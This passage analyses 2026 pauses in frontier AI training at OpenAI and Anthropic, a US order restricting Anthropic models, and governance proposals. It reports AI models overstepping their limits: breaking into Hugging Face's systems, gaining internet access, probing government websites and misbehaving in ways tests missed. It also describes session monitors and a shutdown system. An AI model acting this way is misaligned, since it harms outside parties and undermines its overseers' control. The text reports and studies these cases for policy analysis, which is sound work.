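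Google's search business was so profitable that Google could easily afford to hold LaMDA back. But ChatGPT might take users away from search, which gave Google a reason to stop waiting. Google may have improved LaMDA in the meantime, but competition more likely explains the timing.

A developer that holds back a finished model can keep using and improving it, so this is not strictly a halt. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a closed group of partners, partly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour review before wider use by its own staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says the most worrying behaviour appeared only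 after that review, during monitored use inside the company. A short review before internal use therefore gives limited protection. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training and testing.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on AI models, so they are much closer to single-purpose companies than to parent companies with many products. The table lists six halts that the two companies ordered themselves and one delay to work that had not begun. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.

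| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Terms of restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Staff use of a long-running model | Work on improving it | Unwanted behaviour that tests had missed | Undisclosed | Better results when replaying earlier cases |
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet from research computers | Other research | Break-in at Hugging Face | Varied by type of work | Tighter controls, case by case |
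| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research, products | The break-in and early results from the Astra model | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | More monitoring and security, plus more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra work that did | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Partly still in force on 18 August | Move to more secure systems |
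| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and staff use of its most advanced models | Released products | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Tighter security and no live internet access in training |
| Anthropic, July to August | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other reinforcement learning | Incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks, and longer for some work | New monitoring or a manual review |
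| Anthropic, November to January | The start of its next model's pretraining | Products, and work on security and alignment | None, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI described the earliest of these halts on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Some staff had been using a model designed to work alone for long periods, and it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI cut off access and built a system to monitor whole sessions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new system caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor.

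OpenAI then restored limited access. This pause had real conditions, but OpenAI set them and decided when it had met them. Like Uber's simulation of its fatal crash, the replays tested known failures, and good results on those are only weak evidence about new ones.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had acted outside their test environments. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later let each kind of work resume once it met tighter controls.

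On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had made a larger pause, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

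The trigger is not entirely clear. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, Forlini reports, but in its own announcement it named the break-in as one of two developments behind them. The other was its Astra model. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

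OpenAI therefore followed a costly rule that it had written for itself, unlike some managers in the product experiments. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The new version may be stricter, since OpenAI says it will cover training as well as release. Still, a company is not firmly bound by a rule that it can revise as soon as the rule applies.

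The August pauses did little to delay OpenAI's next product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause affected later ones (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI announced Astra in early September, around the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Fortune (2026) described it as newly released on 8 September, about a month after OpenAI first warned about it.

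The new monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If running those models takes half of a developer's research computing (an invented figure), the same work needs 10% more computing in total. A fixed supply of chips then does about 9% less work, which is like losing almost five weeks a year. Accepting a lasting slowdown of this kind is arguably better evidence of a change in priorities than a short pause, although outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps up the monitoring.

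OpenAI's September halt was shorter but broader. It covered testing as well as training, and staff lost access to the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the halt from 20 September to 1 October and explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed without internet access.

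The public heard about this halt late. OpenAI's dates, and the 11 days given in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), imply that work stopped five days before OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites that summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision a few hours after that disclosure.

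Reporters also counted the pauses differently. Forlini wrote that August was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, while Condon called the September pause the second in three months and dated the first to July. OpenAI's own posts describe five pauses, if one includes restrictions on staff use and on particular kinds of research. Anyone comparing developers by their number of pauses would first have to define a pause.

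### Anthropic's pauses

On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. When OpenAI announced a pause four days later, Axios noted that the companies had swapped roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work after the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own tests. It had also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks, so this pause may have been in force when Anthropic said that no pause was necessary. The two statements are compatible, because a developer can pause some kinds of training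 without pausing all work on a model. But they show that outsiders can learn little about a developer's halts from its general statements on whether to pause.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused only its riskier training environments and had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the time of the announcement. In the meantime, it had built an automatic monitor for those environments. Some remained closed until staff could review them by hand or install a newer version of the monitor. News reports made the pause sound larger than it was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the company paused training of unreleased models.

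In October Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The evaluations continued under this restriction, so it was a partial measure, like most of the others.

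Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards rules he would like governments to adopt. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. He says that no incident prompted the decision.

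If that is right, a company that depends on AI models put off its most important project before any harm had occurred and without being ordered to. It didn't stop any work already under way, so this was closer to delaying a rocket launch than to abandoning a training run. But postponing a run is cheaper than interrupting one, and may be the most practical form of restraint for a developer that has doubts before the run starts.

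Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

The terms of the restart are vague. Amodei gives January as the new date, and his "at least" allows for a longer wait, but he does not say how good the security or alignment must be by then.

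In February, Anthropic had also softened its earlier commitment to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI still had a rule that required it to slow down in August. The delay in November suggests that a company can show restraint without a strict rule, but without one, customers and governments depend on the judgement of whoever runs the company at the time.

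### The US order of 12 June

Only one halt described here took a developer's best models away from paying customers, and the US government caused it. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a directive to limit access to its most powerful models to US nationals. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

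CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive barred only foreign nationals from using the models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, and that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure that it complied. It had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The withdrawal was temporary, and Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

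It is hard to say whether safety decided the matter. Mythos 5 was a version without Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had already judged it too dangerous for public release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, Fable might pose the kind of danger that would lead a government to intervene in other technologies. But the directive would have let any American keep using the models, and an American criminal could misuse them as easily as a foreign one. The government seems to have worried more about who had access than about whether the models were safe to use.

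Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, which makes the motives for the June directive harder to judge.

The case shows that an outside authority can take a frontier model off the market within hours, much faster than the FDA could have forced Elevidys off it, but not that the same government would hold back a project of its own. Condon reports that in September, after OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. An administration that stops foreigners from using a model may still want American developers to build the next one as quickly as possible.

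### Who decides on a restart

OpenAI and Anthropic both decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would restart training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it did not need an outside body's approval to do so. ITER, by contrast, cannot join its reactor's sectors until the French regulator agrees.

OpenAI has since made stopping easier. Under its August rules, when the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that the report is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it was on those who wanted to stop.

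OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out such decisions. The system can halt the output of the models running on OpenAI's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision, and it is designed to stop their output if the system itself fails. These controls are useful, but they concern particular jobs and don't settle who would decide to abandon an expensive model. A fast shutdown also matters little if managers argue for weeks over whether to use it.

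OpenAI came closer to a hold point on 28 September, during the halt. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI described as a goal it was still working towards. OpenAI resumed training three days later, so the restart presumably did not depend on a complete safety case. By November it also required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release.

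OpenAI's nonprofit parent may also have a say in safety decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit must answer for them, including how quickly training resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. The group bases this on commitments that state attorneys general obtained when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August describes the pause in detail but does not mention the nonprofit. A board with no stake in the product could be an effective check, much like the monitors who reviewed Pfizer's trial, but only if it sees the evidence early and expects managers to follow its advice.

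Halts also depend on employees who are willing to report problems. On 9 October, eight days after training resumed, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

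The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

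Neither account can be accepted without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI could have had a legitimate rule and still enforced it in a way that frightened other employees. METR's involvement makes the dispute more serious because OpenAI had brought METR in to review that summer's incidents, and an outside reviewer can't do much if staff are unsure what they may tell it.

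### Other explanations for the pauses

Safety may not have been the only reason for these halts. A developer short of computing power gives up less by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers instead. There is some sign that Anthropic was short. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and blamed this mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which companies usually sign when they need more computing than they have.

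Amodei's explanation accounts for moving more than 100 people to other work better than a chip shortage does. The move doesn't rule out a shortage, though, because employees who build new models have less to do while pretraining waits. A computing shortage explains OpenAI's pauses poorly, because the monitoring OpenAI introduced uses more computing.

Anthropic's spending commitments do not by themselves make a pause in training expensive, because a developer may be able to sell the computing that training would have used. Fortune reports that the commitments come to about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion over a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 units of computing, uses 40 for training and has customers who would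 buy another 30. If it stops training, only 10 units stand idle. The commitments would matter much more if safety required the company to stop selling a model, because it would lose income it needs to pay for the chips.

Both companies also had reasons to look responsible. They were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and Nolan suggests they were competing to appear more attentive to safety without falling behind. Sceptics had already made a similar complaint about the July petition by AI companies' employees. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of virtue signalling and of seeking rules that favour the largest firms. It adds that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves.

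Publicity is a less convincing explanation for the pauses than for the petition. Anthropic did not reveal its summer pause for weeks, and OpenAI apparently waited five days to announce its September halt. Companies that mainly wanted praise would probably have announced their pauses immediately. The companies' public comments about safety also carried some commercial risk, since, according to Axios, some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI.

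Pressure from employees may have mattered more. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. Several prominent people had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. AI developers rely on a fairly small number of specialists, many of whom worry about the technology and could easily find work elsewhere. The risk of losing them is a reason to stop that Morton Thiokol and OceanGate seem to have lacked. In the continuation inequality, such departures would lower X, the expected payoff from carrying on.

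The companies also faced pressure from Congress. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill that August. A developer might pause to avoid a stricter law. But the president opposed a slowdown and no bill had passed, so the companies faced no order as imminent as the one that made British Airways ground Concorde.

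### Single-purpose companies and large firms

The pauses of 2026 show that a single-purpose company can stop, but they are weaker evidence about whether such companies stop less often than others. OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing models during every voluntary pause, so they kept most of their income. Sarepta and bluebird bio faced the harder decision of whether to stop selling a product.

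Both AI companies also had a great deal of money. The Virgin Galactic and cancer-drug cases suggest that this may make a one-product company better able to pause but slower to cancel. None of the AI pauses led to a permanent cancellation on safety grounds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't believe that now, so the promise is untested.

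The pauses also overlapped. Anthropic had stopped its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents, and OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August. There is no sign that they agreed on this, but a company loses less ground if its main rival slows down at about the same time. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if the other carried on at full speed.

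Large firms do not look more willing to stop, although the comparison is rough. By mid-August every major AI developer had reported a recent hacking incident, according to Axios. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system. Yet when Anthropic revealed its pause at the start of September, Nolan described it as only the second leading developer to do so, after OpenAI. Google and Meta could have afforded a pause more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI because they have huge advertising businesses.

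Disclosure may explain part of the difference. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can delay an AI model without having to explain why, while investors and reporters watch OpenAI and Anthropic closely for changes in their plans. Google and Meta may therefore have paused risky work without announcing it. They may also have had less reason to pause, since the July incidents differed in seriousness and OpenAI's was perhaps the worst.

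Both kinds of company have quickly withdrawn products that embarrassed them. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from creating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and began to restore the feature that August. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model excessively flattering. Neither decision put much income at risk. Users could see both problems for themselves, whereas outsiders learn about dangerous behaviour during a training run only if the developer tells them.

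Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs slowing that is "predictable, verifiable" rather than case-by-case decisions. Anthropic's delay may soon offer a small test of this. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. If pretraining begins in January, they should be able to report whether Anthropic finished the security and alignment work or just stopped waiting for it, provided that the company lets them publish their findings.

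## Proposals for who should build frontier AI

Most current proposals would leave frontier AI development with private companies and give someone else more power to slow them down. Some would move it to a government or a group of governments, or stop the work until it is safer. The last column of the table matters because people who disagree or fear blame often fail to make a decision.

| Proposal | Builder | Who could stop the work | If nobody decides |
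|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Private companies | A government agency | Work probably continues once the tests are done |
| Shared limits | Private companies | Each company | Companies wait at the limit, if they keep their word |
| Coordinated pausing | Private companies | Any developer whose model fails a test | Paused work stays paused |
| National project | A federal agency | The agency, the president or Congress | Work continues until the money runs out |
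| Allied partnership | Governments and companies together | The member governments | Depends on the agreement |
| Exclusive international laboratory | One consortium | Its governing body | Everyone else stays banned, but the laboratory may continue |
| Prepared international halt | Nobody, above a set limit | The states that agree to it | The halt continues |
| Voluntary closure | The remaining companies | The closing company's own leaders | The company carries on |

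### Private companies and a government veto

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models much as the United States treats aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. They would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release only because of those dangers.

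In November Amodei went further, and now wants the government to be able to block training runs and use inside a company as well, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. This change is important because a veto over releases would not have covered one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that this model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

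The best argument for a government veto is that outside authorities ordered many of the halts in nuclear power, aviation and driverless cars.

The comparison with aircraft makes the proposal sound stronger than it is, though. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it, so it stays on the ground if the agency does nothing. Amodei asks for a power to block models, which seems to mean that a slow or timid agency would let them through. The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX also shows that an agency with a veto may not use it in time.

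Critics worry that a government would use the power for political ends, and they have some reason to. Nolan describes the Trump administration as restricting and selectively releasing models with few rules or transparency. Amodei proposes requiring a defined administrative process, which would protect companies from favouritism but could delay an urgent halt. A law could address this by allowing a short emergency halt with a hearing afterwards, much as California can suspend a driverless-car permit before hearing the company's case.

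Others think the companies want rules that keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next training run partly meets that challenge. A threshold based on computing power would also exempt most small firms. The proposal could still be a good one even if the companies have selfish motives.

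Amodei wants companies to face liability as well as testing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough either. Mowshowitz, a critic of much of Anthropic's strategy, agrees with both points. Their position also fits the theory of firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause, which implies that lawsuits can't deter a disaster larger than the company's assets.

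Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed and that a veto-proof majority was unlikely.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator can't stop dangerous work that it doesn't know about. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore asks every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, including its training methods. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that the teams would have offices, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI has joined Anthropic in committing to the idea. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. Its *Measurements for understanding the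 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they would track, among other things, the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing.

These evaluators could raise an alarm but not stop anything. The company may also control what they publish. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that Anthropic had removed material. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from helping other developers. That reason is plausible, but readers must take METR's conclusions partly on trust. A government inspector could see the same evidence and act on it without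 publishing it.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but even these are not always enough. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, found that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough.

For now the arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it but described it as a start.

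### Shared limits

The AI company employees who signed July's petition, "Pacing the Frontier", wanted the US government to help build tools for a later slowdown, not an immediate one. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause.

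In OpenAI's more recent and more specific proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI developers would agree on each limit and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing it. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

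Such a limit needs a number that everyone can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, its loss L and its perplexity are

L = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were guessing among 7.4 equally likely pieces of text. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.7. Developers might agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

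Perplexity has the practical advantage that developers can forecast it fairly well from the size of a planned training run. Before spending money on the run, they could learn that it would cross the limit, so escalation of commitment would be less likely.

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) also warns that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. He thinks a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stay at a perplexity of 6.7 for a year while training its model to be much better at hacking. Several of the 2026 pauses concerned reinforcement learning, so pushing developers towards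 more of it could be a serious side effect.

A better measure would not settle who judges the safeguards. If each company decides whether its own safeguards justify the next step, the limit resembles the stopping rules that managers in the product experiments wrote and then ignored. Letting evaluators or rivals check the evidence would help. But a company that never agreed to the limit could ignore it, and ABC News reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown. Amodei himself says that one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk.

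### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause related work too. They would study the danger together and resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions.

This proposal is attractive because a developer that reports bad news doesn't fall behind. In the continuation inequality, a developer loses less by stopping if its rivals stop too. The drug companies that reacted to a rival's failure are only a partial precedent, because they were protecting their own profits. A developer whose own model had passed the test might see no reason to wait.

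Making everyone stop when one model fails would also make false alarms stop each developer more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance in a given year of failing a test although its model is safe. The chance that at least one false alarm stops the whole group is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failure, because it would stop the leaders. Limiting the pause to closely related work would reduce both problems.

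Alaga and Schuett consider several versions of a coordinated pause, from a voluntary scheme backed by public pressure to a legal requirement. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break competition law. Amodei also expects some forms of coordination to need government support. Under a legal requirement, developers would still discover the danger, but an outside authority could enforce the pause and decide when it ended.

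### A national project

Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into public agencies if investors give up on them. Their research would continue in something like a national laboratory under Congress. Local or regional public bodies could own the data centres and run them like electricity or water utilities. Schneier and Sanders expect a public laboratory to limit training according to its cost and public benefit, whereas private companies keep doing larger training runs to impress investors.

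Schneier and Sanders propose nationalising the companies mainly because they may never make enough money, so the plan would not apply to a company that was dangerous but profitable. It would also leave Google and Meta in private hands, and the new agency would have to compete with them. A promise of rescue would also weaken the companies' incentive to limit their losses, which Schneier and Sanders partly address by refusing any payout to executives or investors.

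Some proposals take America's public laboratories as a model, citing their successes in spaceflight and nuclear power. Those successes show that public bodies can invent things, but the Challenger launch and the Savannah River reactors suggest that they are less reliable at stopping work on safety grounds.

A fuller national project would bring all the leading American developers' work under one agency, as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb. The government could then stop all that work with one decision, without worrying that a domestic rival would take over. Yet the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for stopping. It began because American leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and it continued after Germany surrendered. Few of its scientists left, as Joseph Rotblat did in 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Few members of Congress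 knew what they were paying for, so Congress could not have refused the money as it later did for the supersonic transport.

A national AI project could have better safeguards. Congress could fund it one stage at a time, with a required pause before each large training run. A body with no responsibility for cost or schedule could decide whether the run goes ahead. The Columbia accident investigators recommended a similar body for the space shuttle. Staff could have a legal right to take warnings to members of Congress with security clearance. These safeguards would require people outside the project to see secret work, and some of them would have to be willing to embarrass a president who had promised results.

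### One project or several

Merging projects removes a reason to continue, but it may also remove the people most able to stop them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of five private developers has a 20% chance of abandoning a dangerous line of work, and an outside authority has a 50% chance of stopping all five. The work stops altogether about 50% of the time, almost always because of the authority, since all five developers would very rarely stop on their own.

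Now suppose the government merges them into a single project that also has a 20% chance of stopping itself. If the authority has only a 10% chance of stopping a project that its own government runs, the chance of a halt is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

In this example, the merger makes a halt less likely. It would make a halt more likely if the authority had less than about a 28% chance of stopping the private companies. So the case for a national project is strongest where regulation of private developers is weak and likely to stay weak. Someone who thinks Congress will soon create a strong regulator has much less reason to want a national project.

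*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines a broader version of this question. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but China might respond by racing harder. Centralising could also allow tighter security for the project's models, though it would make the project a more obvious target. Forethought leaned against centralising, mainly because whoever controlled the project might gain enormous power with few checks on it. OpenAI's November statement also lists preventing a concentration of power as a benefit of competition.

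Supporters of a single project can reply that a few private companies already hold considerable power, and that voters can remove a government. This is a fair point if the companies are unregulated, but it is less convincing if the project is secret or if its AI could help a government avoid losing the next election.

### A partnership between allies

Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes that a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies carry out frontier training runs. The partnership is one of four institutions that Belfield's paper proposes for governing AI through control of computing. The others are national regulation, an international agency to monitor that regulation, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries with approved rules. Belfield argues that the partnership would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than a project run by one large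 company or one state.

A multinational project has an advantage over a purely national one because other members could object if the leading country took risks. How much their objections counted would depend on the voting rule and on where the chips were. If all the data centres were in the United States, the work could continue even if an ally withdrew its money and staff.

Withdrawing from a partnership can also be hard. When Britain's new government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, it found that its treaty with France had no provision for leaving, and it feared having to pay damages. The project went ahead. To be able to stop, an AI partnership would need to let members refuse the next stage without penalty.

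Belfield models the monitoring agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the chip agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and can report a state to the UN Security Council, but it can't order a reactor to shut down, which national regulators and governments have done. An IAEA for AI would therefore be most useful for confirming that national regulators were doing their work, and would be a weak substitute for them.

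William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, suggest Intelsat as a different precedent for a joint project. Intelsat was an international organisation, created in 1964, that owned and ran a network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer it to CERN and the Manhattan Project as a model because AGI would probably be used mostly for business. Through Intelsat, the United States gained allies' money and support while keeping most of the control. It began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members.

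A rule like that would give the United States a veto and let a large enough group of allies block work it wanted. Intelsat is therefore a promising model for deciding whether to begin a training run, provided each run needs a new vote. But satellites posed no comparable danger, so Intelsat's record doesn't show whether its members would give up profitable work for safety. Intelsat also became a private company in 2001, which suggests that a joint project with commercial aims may not stay under public control.

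### CERN for AI

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested a CERN for AGI, with a monitoring body like the IAEA. According to Berkowitz, he also endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan in September but said its details needed work. European politicians also use the phrase "CERN for AI", often for shared computing centres that would help European scientists and companies catch up. Such a plan adds a builder without replacing the existing ones, so it does little to make stopping easier and could intensify the race.

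Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) propose a much stricter arrangement, in which a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would enforce a ban on everyone else and share the benefits. MAGIC could wait years for safety research without a rival overtaking it, which would remove the strongest commercial and military reasons for continuing.

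CERN is a weak precedent for giving one AI laboratory a monopoly or for keeping its work secret. CERN's founding agreement keeps it out of military work and requires it to make its results generally available, while an AI laboratory worried about misuse would have to protect its models from theft. CERN's members also did not forbid other countries to build colliders. CERN does show that states can jointly pay for an expensive laboratory over many decades, but it judged its own safety review.

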